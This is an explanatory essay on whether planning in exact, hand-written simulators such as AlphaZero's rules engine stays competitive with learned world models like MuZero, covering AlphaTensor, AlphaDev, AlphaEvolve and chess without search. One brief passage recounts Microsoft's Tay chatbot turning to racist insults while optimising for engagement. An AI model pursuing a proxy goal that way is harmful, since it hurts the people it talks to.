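# Whether planning in fixed simulators can stay competitive as learned world models advance

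## What is the difference between a fixed simulator and a learned world model?

In artificial intelligence, planning means comparing possible courses of action by their predicted outcomes before taking any of them. A program that does this, called a planner, needs a way to predict the result of each action. Programmers can provide one by writing the rules of the task as code. A chess program, for instance, contains a routine that takes a position and a move and returns the resulting position. Such a routine is a fixed simulator, meaning that people wrote it and training does not change it. A learned world model is instead trained on data, such as recorded games, video or text, to predict what follows from a state and an action.

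A fixed simulator can be exact or approximate. The chess routine is exact because it matches the game's rules in every case. An engineer's hand-written simulation of a robot arm is also fixed, but it only approximates friction and wear.

Both approaches are old. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of an internal model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives and pick the best. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU used a handcrafted model to answer questions about blocks on a tabletop. Handcrafted models did not scale to more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models. Deep learning later revived them in learned form. Handcrafted models stayed in use for board games,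 since the rules of a game like chess are short and complete.

### The vocabulary of planning, on a small board

Take a game of noughts and crosses with three squares left and crosses to move. The numbers mark the empty squares.

```
X | O | O
4 | X | 6
7 | X | O
```

The state is the marks on the board and whose turn it is. An action is a move open to the player, here a cross in square 4, 6 or 7. The transition is the step from a state and an action to the next state, and in this game the rules fully determine it. The reward is the score the task gives, which comes only at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in a given state; a player who usually spots threats might choose square 6 with probability 0.9. A value function gives the expected result from a given state. A rollout is a sequence of simulated steps, such as cross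 in 6, nought in 4, cross in 7, draw. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the customary letters s for state, a for action, r for reward, π for policy and V for value.

A planner that looks two moves ahead, one for each side, needs six positions from the simulator, because crosses have three moves and noughts have two replies to each. If crosses play in 4 or 7, noughts can reply in 6, complete the right-hand column and win. The planner assumes that the opponent will choose whichever reply is worst for crosses, so it gives both moves a value of −1. If crosses play in 6, neither reply ends the game, but each leaves a single empty square, so the planner can play both positions out to find their values. A nought in 4 leads to a draw, while a nought in 7 lets crosses complete the middle row. The planner assumes the opponent will take the draw, so it gives square 6 a value of 0,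 the best of the three. Programmers call this method minimax.

Chess has too many possible lines for a planner to play each one to the end, so chess programs stop after some number of moves and estimate how good the position is. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) divides this design into a search function, which looks ahead, and an evaluation function, which scores a position. Alan Turing proposed the design in 1952, and Deep Blue used it to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Only the search function needs the simulator, which it uses at every step.

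Minimax programs are designed to examine every move. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, builds a tree of possible futures by sampling, mostly from the branches that look best, so it skips some moves by design. Plaat, who had worked on minimax programs for years, recalls that it nonetheless did much better than minimax in Go.

### AlphaZero, step by step

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The strongest chess programs of the time scored positions using features that human experts had chosen, such as pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero scores them with a neural network instead, but it still relies on hand-written rules of each game.

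The network takes a position s and outputs a policy p and a value function v, written (p, v) = f(s). The policy gives a probability for each move, and the value function estimates the final result as a number between −1 and +1. Both outputs are uninformative before the network is trained.

The search starts from the current position and runs many short simulations, each in three stages. In the selection stage, the program walks down the tree it has built so far, taking at each position the move a with the highest score:

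score(a) = Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value the search has found below move a, and P(s,a) is the network's probability for that move. N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the sum of those counts over all moves from s. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the full rule for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which kept AlphaZero's constants in board games. C is nearly constant, rising from 1.25 to only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

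We can illustrate the rule with invented figures for the noughts-and-crosses position. Suppose a poorly trained network favours square 4, and nine simulations have already run. Q ranges from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | P | N | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.31 = 0.51 |
| Square 6 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 + 0.28 = 0.83 |
| Square 7 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.38 = 0.63 |

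The tenth simulation goes to square 6 because the results there have been better, even though the network rated another square highest. Square 7 ranks above square 4 mostly because the search has hardly explored it.

The expansion stage begins when the walk reaches the edge of the tree. The rules engine plays the chosen move, which produces a position not yet in the tree, and the network evaluates it. If the game is over, the search uses the true result from the engine instead of v. In the backup stage, the program carries the value back along the path and updates Q and N for every move on it.

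During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. The share of simulations that visited each possible move gives that move a new probability, π. These probabilities are generally better than the network's raw ones, p, because they include the look-ahead. In a match, the program plays the most visited move.

Self-play supplies the training data. The program plays both sides, picking moves in proportion to their visits so that the games vary, and at the end the rules engine scores the final position as z: −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the game then becomes a training example, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

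l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the searches in the next games, which makes them better. Silver and colleagues started from random parameters, used no human games, and generated 44 million games of self-play for chess.

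| Part of AlphaZero | Fixed or learned |
|---|---|
| The position that follows from a move | Fixed (rules engine) |
| The list of legal moves | Fixed (rules engine) |
| The end of the game and its result | Fixed (rules engine) |
| The search procedure | Fixed (written by programmers) |
| Move probabilities, p | Learned from self-play |
| Expected result, v | Learned from self-play |

Schrittwieser and colleagues identify the top three rows as the places where AlphaZero's search relies on the rules. MuZero's search uses a learned network in all three. Nearly everything that makes AlphaZero strong is therefore learned, and it plans in a fixed simulator only in a narrow sense. Training never changes which position follows from a move, so a bad network will make the program play badly but cannot put an illegal position into the search tree.

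### Models that learn what happens next

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward, often use "world model" in a strict sense. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a learned transition function, T(s′ | s, a), together with a learned predictor of reward. The transition function gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action a. It does the same job as the rules engine, but its output is a prediction. Other researchers use the term more loosely. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), it can also cover video predictors and even the predictive structure implicit in a large policy.

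Three kinds of learned world model matter most for the comparison with fixed simulators. A latent model, such as Dreamer, compresses each observation into a compact set of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. A video model, such as Genie 3, generates the next frames of a scene in response to an agent's actions. A language-model simulator writes the next state as text, without running code for the rules.

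The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways a planner can use a learned model. It can search through possible futures each time it makes a decision, as AlphaZero does with its rules engine, or it can train a policy beforehand on experience simulated by the model. Searching at decision time is much slower, but it lets the same model serve any goal, including goals nobody had in mind when training it.

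### Simulators and verifiers

A simulator takes a state and an action and returns the next state, while a verifier takes a finished answer and checks whether it is correct. A proof checker, for example, is a verifier that accepts a complete formal proof only if every step follows. A test suite, the set of checks programmers run on a piece of software, is also a verifier, but it can give the wrong result if the tests are incomplete or wrong.

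Simulation and verification are easy to confuse in board games because one program does both. Silver and colleagues list AlphaZero's uses of the rules, which include generating the positions that result from a sequence of moves (simulation) and scoring finished games (verification). In other fields, a tool may do only one of these jobs. Multiplying two numbers verifies a proposed factorisation but doesn't predict the consequences of any action. A weather model predicts tomorrow's rain but doesn't test whether a plan for tomorrow is good.

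A planner with a simulator can compare first steps before completing a plan. A system with only a verifier can check many complete candidates and keep those that pass, but it needs another way to produce them. An exact simulator guarantees that the forecast is correct, while an exact verifier guarantees that the accepted answer is correct. A value function guarantees neither, because it estimates the final outcome from an intermediate point.

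### What makes a planner competitive

A planning method is competitive if developers would choose it without being required to. Their choice depends on its strength, cost, reliability and the range of tasks it can handle.

Strength is how well a method performs on a task that both methods can attempt. For chess programs, a match measures it. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the peer-reviewed account of AlphaZero, reports that of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Researchers often convert such results into Elo ratings, where a wider gap between two players means a more lopsided expected score.

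Building and running a planning system takes computing power, data and human labour. To train AlphaZero at chess, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games for about nine hours. That computation went into training the policy and the value function; the simulator only required people to write down the rules. In play, AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Learned models vary widely in how much computing power they need to run. MuZero's search needs about as much as AlphaZero's. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that models that predict whole images need a lot of computing power because each prediction contains so many numbers.

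Reliability is how often a model's predictions hold, especially when conditions change. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Harvard and MIT tested a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. A planner searching an exact street map would have deleted the blocked streets and searched again.

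Fixed simulators look weakest in the range of problems they can handle. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) observe in *MuZero* that programs like AlphaZero must be given the rules or an accurate simulator, which makes them hard to apply to messy real-world problems. A planner can be the strongest in the world at chess and still be unable to compete with a learned model in a kitchen, where nobody can write down the rules.

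One argument is that the same narrowness makes planning in a fixed simulator safer. AlphaZero's chess network takes in 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, which record the pieces, the recent positions, castling rights and a few counters, and it returns probabilities for 4,672 possible moves. These inputs and outputs can represent only chess positions and moves, so the program cannot plan about anything else, including the computer that runs it and the people who operate it. If developers replace the rules with a model learned from the wider world, they may lose that protection.

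## Which problems come with an exact simulator?

AlphaZero's method works in chess because the rules leave nothing out. To use it on another task, programmers need four things:

1. A complete state, which records everything that affects what happens next.
2. Rules that settle every transition, or give the exact odds where chance plays a part.
3. A goal that a program can compute from the state.
4. Steps cheap enough to run millions of times, as AlphaZero's self-play and search require.

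With a complete state and complete rules, a simulator can be exact. A computable goal and cheap steps make it useful to a planner.

| Task | Complete state? | Rules for every transition? | Computable goal? | Cheap steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Program search | Yes | Yes, except for running time | Partly: tests can miss errors | Depends on the program |
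| Robotics | No: friction and hidden obstacles | Only approximately | For some tasks | Yes, if approximate |
| Office work | No: other people's knowledge and plans | No | Rarely | No |
| Negotiation | No: the other side's limits | No | Partly: price, but not goodwill | No |

A task can have an exact simulator even if some information is hidden from the player. A poker program cannot see its opponents' cards, but it has the full rules and the exact odds of every deal. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reports that one such program, Libratus, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of play in 2017. Negotiation also involves hidden information, but it has no exact simulator because no set of rules determines how the other side will respond to an offer.

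Office work can't yet be simulated exactly, for similar reasons. Suppose an assistant has to choose between sending a client a draft today and waiting for a colleague's figures. A simulator would have to predict when the colleague will finish and how the client will react, then score the result, and nobody knows how to write code that does this.

### Matrix multiplication as a game

Some problems that look nothing like games, such as matrix multiplication, meet all four conditions once someone restates them. Computers constantly multiply matrices (grids of numbers) in graphics and in neural networks. The schoolbook method for two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven, though it uses more additions. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because a programmer can treat a large matrix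 as a 2×2 grid of blocks and use the same method again to multiply the blocks. For 4×4 matrices, two rounds of the method take 7² = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game for a DeepMind program called AlphaTensor. If the entries of two 2×2 matrices are a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, and the entries of their product are c₁ to c₄, reading row by row, then c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃. A 4×4×4 cube of numbers, called a tensor, can record which terms are added to give each entry of the product. It has a 1 in the cells (a₁, b₁, c₁) and (a₂, b₃, c₁) for the two terms in c₁. The other three entries of the product account for six more 1s, and every other cell holds a 0.

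- State: the cube as it now stands, S. The game starts from the cube just described.
- Move: the player picks three lists of numbers, u, v and w. Each move stands for one multiplication. The list u sets which entries of the first matrix to combine, v does the same for the second matrix, and w sets where in the product the result goes. The program then updates the cube to S − u⊗v⊗w, where the cell (i, j, k) of u⊗v⊗w holds the number uᵢvⱼwₖ.
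- End: the game stops when every cell is 0, or when the player reaches a limit on moves.
- Result: each move costs one point. A player who runs out of moves pays a further penalty, based on what is left in the cube.

If u, v and w are all (1, 0, 0, 0), the move changes only cell (a₁, b₁, c₁), from 1 to 0. The schoolbook method empties the cube with eight moves of that kind and scores −8. One of Strassen's moves sets all three lists to (1, 0, 0, 1). It stands for the multiplication (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) and changes eight cells. Two of them go from 1 to 0, but the other six go from 0 to −1, so later moves have to return those six to 0. Strassen's method empties the cube in seven moves and scores −7.

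Once the cube is empty, the moves add up to the original cube, so they form a method that works for any pair of matrices, without a separate proof. Each step is a subtraction, which is exact and takes little computation. The search is difficult because most interesting cases have more than 10¹² possible moves, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. AlphaTensor therefore uses a tree search like AlphaZero's on moves sampled from its network. Fawzi and colleagues also trained the network on 5 million puzzles with known solutions, which they made by adding up random moves.

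AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices in 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Fawzi and colleagues kept the arithmetic exact by allowing only a fixed set of whole numbers, such as −2 to 2, in the lists of coefficients. They acknowledge that this restriction could make the program miss good methods.

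### From games to evaluators

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to short computer programs. Its system, AlphaDev, builds a program by adding one processor instruction per move. The state is the program so far and the contents of memory after running it on test inputs. The score depends on whether the program's outputs are correct and how fast it runs. AlphaDev sorted three numbers in 17 instructions, where the best human program took 18, and five numbers in 42 instead of 46. A brute-force check of roughly 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with shortcuts, showed that 17 is the minimum for three numbers. The maintainers of a standard C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines.

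AlphaDev's simulator reproduces the effect of each instruction exactly, but not the program's running time. Other activity on a computer disturbs the timing, so Mankowitz and colleagues timed each program they measured many times on several machines. This was too slow to do during the search, so AlphaDev relied on a network trained to predict running times, and the researchers measured fewer than 0.002% of the programs AlphaDev generated. The correctness test was also weaker outside sorting. For a routine that decodes stored numbers, AlphaDev found a program about three times as fast as the human one, but the researchers scored its correctness on only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses.

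FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced, does without exact steps altogether. A language model writes candidate programs, and an evaluator runs each one and scores it. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe as a substantial enhancement of FunSearch, works in a loop:

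1. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator.
2. The system picks an earlier program from its database, along with others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and returns one or more scores.
5. The system stores the program and its scores, and the loop repeats.

For mathematical problems, the evaluator is usually short. If the aim is to find a large graph with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size.

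AlphaTensor and AlphaDev are planners in the full sense because they compare sequences of moves by their simulated outcomes before choosing one. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are mostly not planners in this sense. A language model proposes candidate programs, and evaluators score the finished ones. These evaluators are closer to verifiers than to simulators because they can't work out what follows from the next line of a half-written program.

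It is less clear how much the evolutionary search itself contributes. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time, the results got worse on both problems they tested. But *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) cites work by Gideoni and colleagues in which a simple baseline did well against open-source versions of AlphaEvolve.

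### Results from 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had improved the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. It outperformed AlphaTensor, which DeepMind had built for this problem. Its method for 4×4 matrices needed 48 multiplications and used complex numbers, whereas AlphaTensor could choose only from a set of whole numbers. A month later, Dumas and Pernet converted the method into one that uses only fractions and whole numbers (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, 2025).

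| Year | Source of the 4×4 method | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen's method, used twice | 49 | Any arithmetic |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Modulo 2 only |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | With complex numbers |
| 2025 | Dumas and Pernet | 48 | Any arithmetic in which 1 + 1 is not 0 |

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for instance, it arranged 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

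Multiplying two very large n×n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, and the smallest possible ω is unknown. The schoolbook method gives 3 and Strassen's gives about 2.81. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the best upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. About 60% of that gain came from the researchers' own reformulation of the problem and a new optimisation method, and the rest came from AlphaEvolve's refinements. Fawzi and colleagues note that research on this exponent does not produce practical algorithms, so the gain is mainly theoretical.

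Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists applications outside mathematics. AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that looks for workable settings for a power grid, raising its success rate from 14% to over 88%. The logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to improve its routing by 10.4%. Google DeepMind reported these figures itself and chose which results to publish. The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to customers in July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

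### The cost of recasting a problem

In all these cases, people had to put the problem into a form that a program could score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator. Most of the mathematical discoveries in Novikov and colleagues' paper came from problems suggested by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to formulate them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a programmer supplying expert instructions and a first version of the code as well as the evaluator. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers' starting code should already work correctly.

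*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and scoring methods that led to valid solutions. A poor scoring function can limit the search. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve seemed sensitive to the scoring function and ran out of computing power on larger cases. An earlier paper already had better bounds for one of the two families of problems, although the mathematicians were using AlphaEvolve to explore methods rather than set records.

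The other main problem is the amount of computing power needed. AlphaTensor trained for a week on 64 cores of Google's specialised chips, while another 1,600 processes played games to supply the data. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate.

Recasting problems has nevertheless become easier. AlphaTensor needed a purpose-built network and a game designed around one kind of problem, whereas AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimisation program. Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to speed up code for training Google's Gemini models, and reported that this took days instead of several months of engineering.

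### Physics engines

A physics engine is a program that computes how simulated objects move, collide and slide. It is fixed but not exact, because its hand-written equations simplify how real surfaces behave and because engineers have to estimate quantities such as friction.

A made-up example shows how this can mislead a planner. A robot must lift a block that weighs 10 newtons by squeezing it between two fingers as gently as possible. Friction can support a weight of 2μF, where F is the force from each finger and μ measures how well the surfaces grip. The simulator uses μ = 0.5, so the planner chooses a force of 10 newtons per finger, which is just enough. If the true value is 0.4, that squeeze supports only 8 newtons and the block falls. More search would not help, because every simulated grasp uses the same wrong value of μ. Asking for the gentlest grip makes the problem worse, because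 the best plan in the simulator then has no margin for error.

Engineers call this mismatch the gap between simulation and reality. Chess has no such gap because the rules define the game. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that simulators gave a robot arm enough basic physics to start learning but missed the details of how surfaces touch. Tasks like screwing on a bottle cap therefore also required practice in the real world.

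An inexact simulator can still be good enough if mistakes do little harm and someone checks the results. Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in its data centres, scoring each candidate in a simulator built from past workloads. This is the closest AlphaEvolve comes to planning, because it compares policies by their predicted effects before anyone adopts them. Past workloads don't perfectly predict future ones, so Novikov and colleagues tested the winning rule on recent data that the search had not used, and measured its effect again after Google adopted it. The rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. It only ranked machines that the scheduler had already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but could not send a job to an unsuitable machine.

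### Is the reach of exact simulators still narrow?

In 2018 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that he was not sure AlphaZero's ideas would generalise easily, because "Games are a very, very unusual thing." According to the same article, faster hardware would encourage engineers to pose more problems as games. Both views have held up in part. Researchers have since recast matrix multiplication, sorting, job scheduling and delivery routing as games.

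But much of this growth came from using evaluators that do less than an exact simulator. AlphaTensor needs the exact state after every move, while AlphaEvolve needs only a score for a finished program. In some of Google DeepMind's examples, such as the power grid, the program being improved is itself a learned model. Evaluators have therefore spread to many more problems than exact simulators have.

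Of the four conditions, recasting has most relaxed the need for steps that take little compute. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and each evaluation can run for hours.

A computable goal is harder to supply. People can often find a number to stand in for what they want, but it may be the wrong one. Quanta Magazine gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 whose objective was to engage people. It began making racist insults, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

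If the state or the rules are incomplete, recasting the task can replace it with a simpler one but cannot fill in the missing facts. Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, describes doing this for a robot that has to cross an unfamiliar building. The robot cannot plan an exact path because it does not know where the obstacles are. Stein and his colleagues instead had it choose among abstract actions, each of which meant going to one edge of the map it had built so far and exploring beyond it. The robot would then either reach its goal or fail and have to pick another edge. A tree search found the action with the lowest expected cost, and in simulation the robot reached its goal much faster than one that treated all unknown space as open.

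The researchers defined the actions and the two possible outcomes of each, but machine learning estimated the probability of each outcome, so the planner was only as reliable as those estimates. Stein adds that the same model would be useless for a robot that had to wash dishes. A programmer could also reduce a negotiation to a list of offers and replies, but the probability of each reply would still have to come from a learned model of the people negotiating.

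## When the rules are known, does an exact simulator still win?

Board games allow the cleanest comparison of exact and learned models because researchers can test both on the same game with the same kind of search. DeepMind came close to that comparison with MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the rules engine inside it with a neural network.

### How MuZero looks ahead without the rules

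MuZero has three learned functions, which Schrittwieser and colleagues write as follows:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function, h, turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions, into a block of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function, g, replaces the rules engine. It takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and any reward. The prediction function, f, gives move probabilities and an expected result for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. The superscript k counts imagined steps from the real position.

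The search uses the real game only at its starting position, to find out which moves are legal. Deeper in the tree it can try illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give them very little probability because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

In board games, MuZero's loss is AlphaZero's loss added up over the present position and five imagined steps:

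l = Σₖ₌₀⁵ [(zₜ₊ₖ − vᵏ)² − πₜ₊ₖᵀ log pᵏ] + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, and πₜ₊ₖ is the move probabilities the search produced when the real game reached that point. For Atari games, the loss also has a term for the reward at each step, and z combines the rewards of the next few steps with an estimate of the rewards after that.

Suppose two players continue the earlier game of noughts and crosses with a cross in 6, a nought in 4 and a cross in 7, and draw. Training feeds those moves through g one at a time. After the first move, the value should be 0 and the move probabilities should match those the search gave noughts at that point. The loss doesn't measure whether the hidden state records a cross in square 6. Any hidden state works if it leads to the right values and moves. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if planning in it gives the same values as planning in the real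 task, even if its states look nothing like the real ones.

MuZero still needs an exact simulator to learn chess or Go, though it does not use one to look ahead. It trains on games against itself, and the simulator runs those games, rejects illegal moves and scores the results.

### MuZero against AlphaZero

Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with AlphaZero at 800 simulations per move. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. It did slightly better in Go, even though its network had 16 blocks of layers and AlphaZero's had 20.

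"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" suggests that MuZero's hidden states may store the results of earlier computation, so that each imagined step adds to the network's analysis of the position. A rules engine returns only the new position, which AlphaZero's network then has to evaluate from scratch. If this is right, a learned model could be worth having even when the rules are available. But MuZero's lead over AlphaZero was small, and the programs differed in other ways too. In chess, for instance, MuZero's network received the last 100 positions and AlphaZero's only the last eight.

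Longer searches are a harder test of a learned model, because small errors might do little harm in a short search and a lot in a long one. MuZero's training searches in Go took about 0.1 seconds each. When Schrittwieser and colleagues then allowed up to 10 seconds, MuZero kept improving and kept pace with AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect model.

The result was different in Atari, where MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per move. Its average score across 57 games rose until about 100 simulations per move, then levelled off and fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the model was probably less accurate in Atari than in Go. They also found that MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation, which means following its policy without looking ahead. By the end of training, the policy seemed to have learned most of what search could add. They conclude that models help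 most in games that need precise look-ahead, such as Go.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

A program can match AlphaZero without learning the rules correctly. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined this in three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The researchers trained 30 copies of MuZero on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout. Because all three tasks run on exact code, they could compare the total reward that MuZero's model predicted for any sequence of actions with the true total.

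The predictions were very accurate one or two steps ahead and got worse with each further step, even for the actions MuZero preferred. He and colleagues then checked every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four in the other two. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies the same program learned later. This limits planning, because a planner can't find a better strategy if its model gives that strategy a low score.

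To measure the effect on planning, He and colleagues ran the same tree search with MuZero's model and with the exact one. They replaced the value network with random rollouts so that differences in the results would come from the model. In some runs, they also removed the learned policy's guidance, so the search treated every action as equally promising.

Unguided search with MuZero's model did far worse than with the exact model in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. When the policy guided the search, planning with MuZero's model improved on the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though by less than planning with the exact model did. It brought no improvement in Breakout. He et al. conclude that MuZero's policy both saves time and keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model can predict.

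These findings are compatible with MuZero's success in Go, because none of the tasks is a board game and MuZero normally does have its value network. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of MuZero on two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), and on three Atari games. They added a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen, and found that it made little difference to how well the programs played.

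In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few imagined moves and blurry after 20 moves. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts blurred sooner or vanished. One Gomoku search tree contained a stone on an occupied point, and a line in which White completed five in a row after Black had already won. AlphaZero's search cannot produce either, because the rules engine would reject the first and end the game before the second. Yet the impossible positions did little damage in MuZero's search, whose predicted result stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

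Guei and colleagues attribute this to the way tree search averages its results. The error in the search's estimate of a move's value is the average error of all the positions examined below that move. In Go, the error of a single prediction grew with depth, but the average error shrank as the search averaged over more steps, because some predictions were too high and others too low. Averaging would not help if most of the predictions were wrong in the same direction.

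They then varied the number of simulations per move. Performance in Go and Gomoku kept improving as the searches grew. In Pong it stayed flat because the program already had a near-perfect score, and in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man it fell once the searches reached thousands of simulations. These programs had small networks and trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, so longer searches might not hurt a larger MuZero. A long search with exact rules can also go wrong if the value function is poor, but it cannot reach an impossible position.

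### Chess without search

Chess programs can also do without a simulator by not searching at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in 10 million human games from the website Lichess, which gave 15.3 billion examples. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to reproduce these estimates. To play, the program picks the legal move that the network scores highest.

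The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on Lichess. Against other programs on the same site, it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap: humans resign lost positions while programs play on, programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

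They also ran a tournament to rate the network and several engines on the same scale. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design.

| Program | Search | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network alone | None | 1992 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 |
| Leela, value network alone | None | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 |
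| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 |

On the Elo scale, a player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's lead in rating points. Stockfish's 636-point lead over the transformer gives it an expected score of about 97%. Searching with the exact rules added 440 Elo points to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's.

The transformer also needed more help from exact software than "without search" suggests. Ordinary code listed the legal moves and checked for draws by repetition. When the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, it sometimes played aimlessly instead of finishing the game, so Stockfish confirmed the win and chose the move. Ruoss and colleagues had moved most of the searching from play into training, using Stockfish's search to produce the training data. That would have taken 8,864 days on a single processor.

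### A language model as the rules engine

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues removed the rules engine from play. They trained MAV, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, on text records of board games. Given a position and a move, MAV writes out the new position, the legal moves, an estimated chance of winning for each, and the best move. A tree search can then use MAV in place of both AlphaZero's network and its rules engine.

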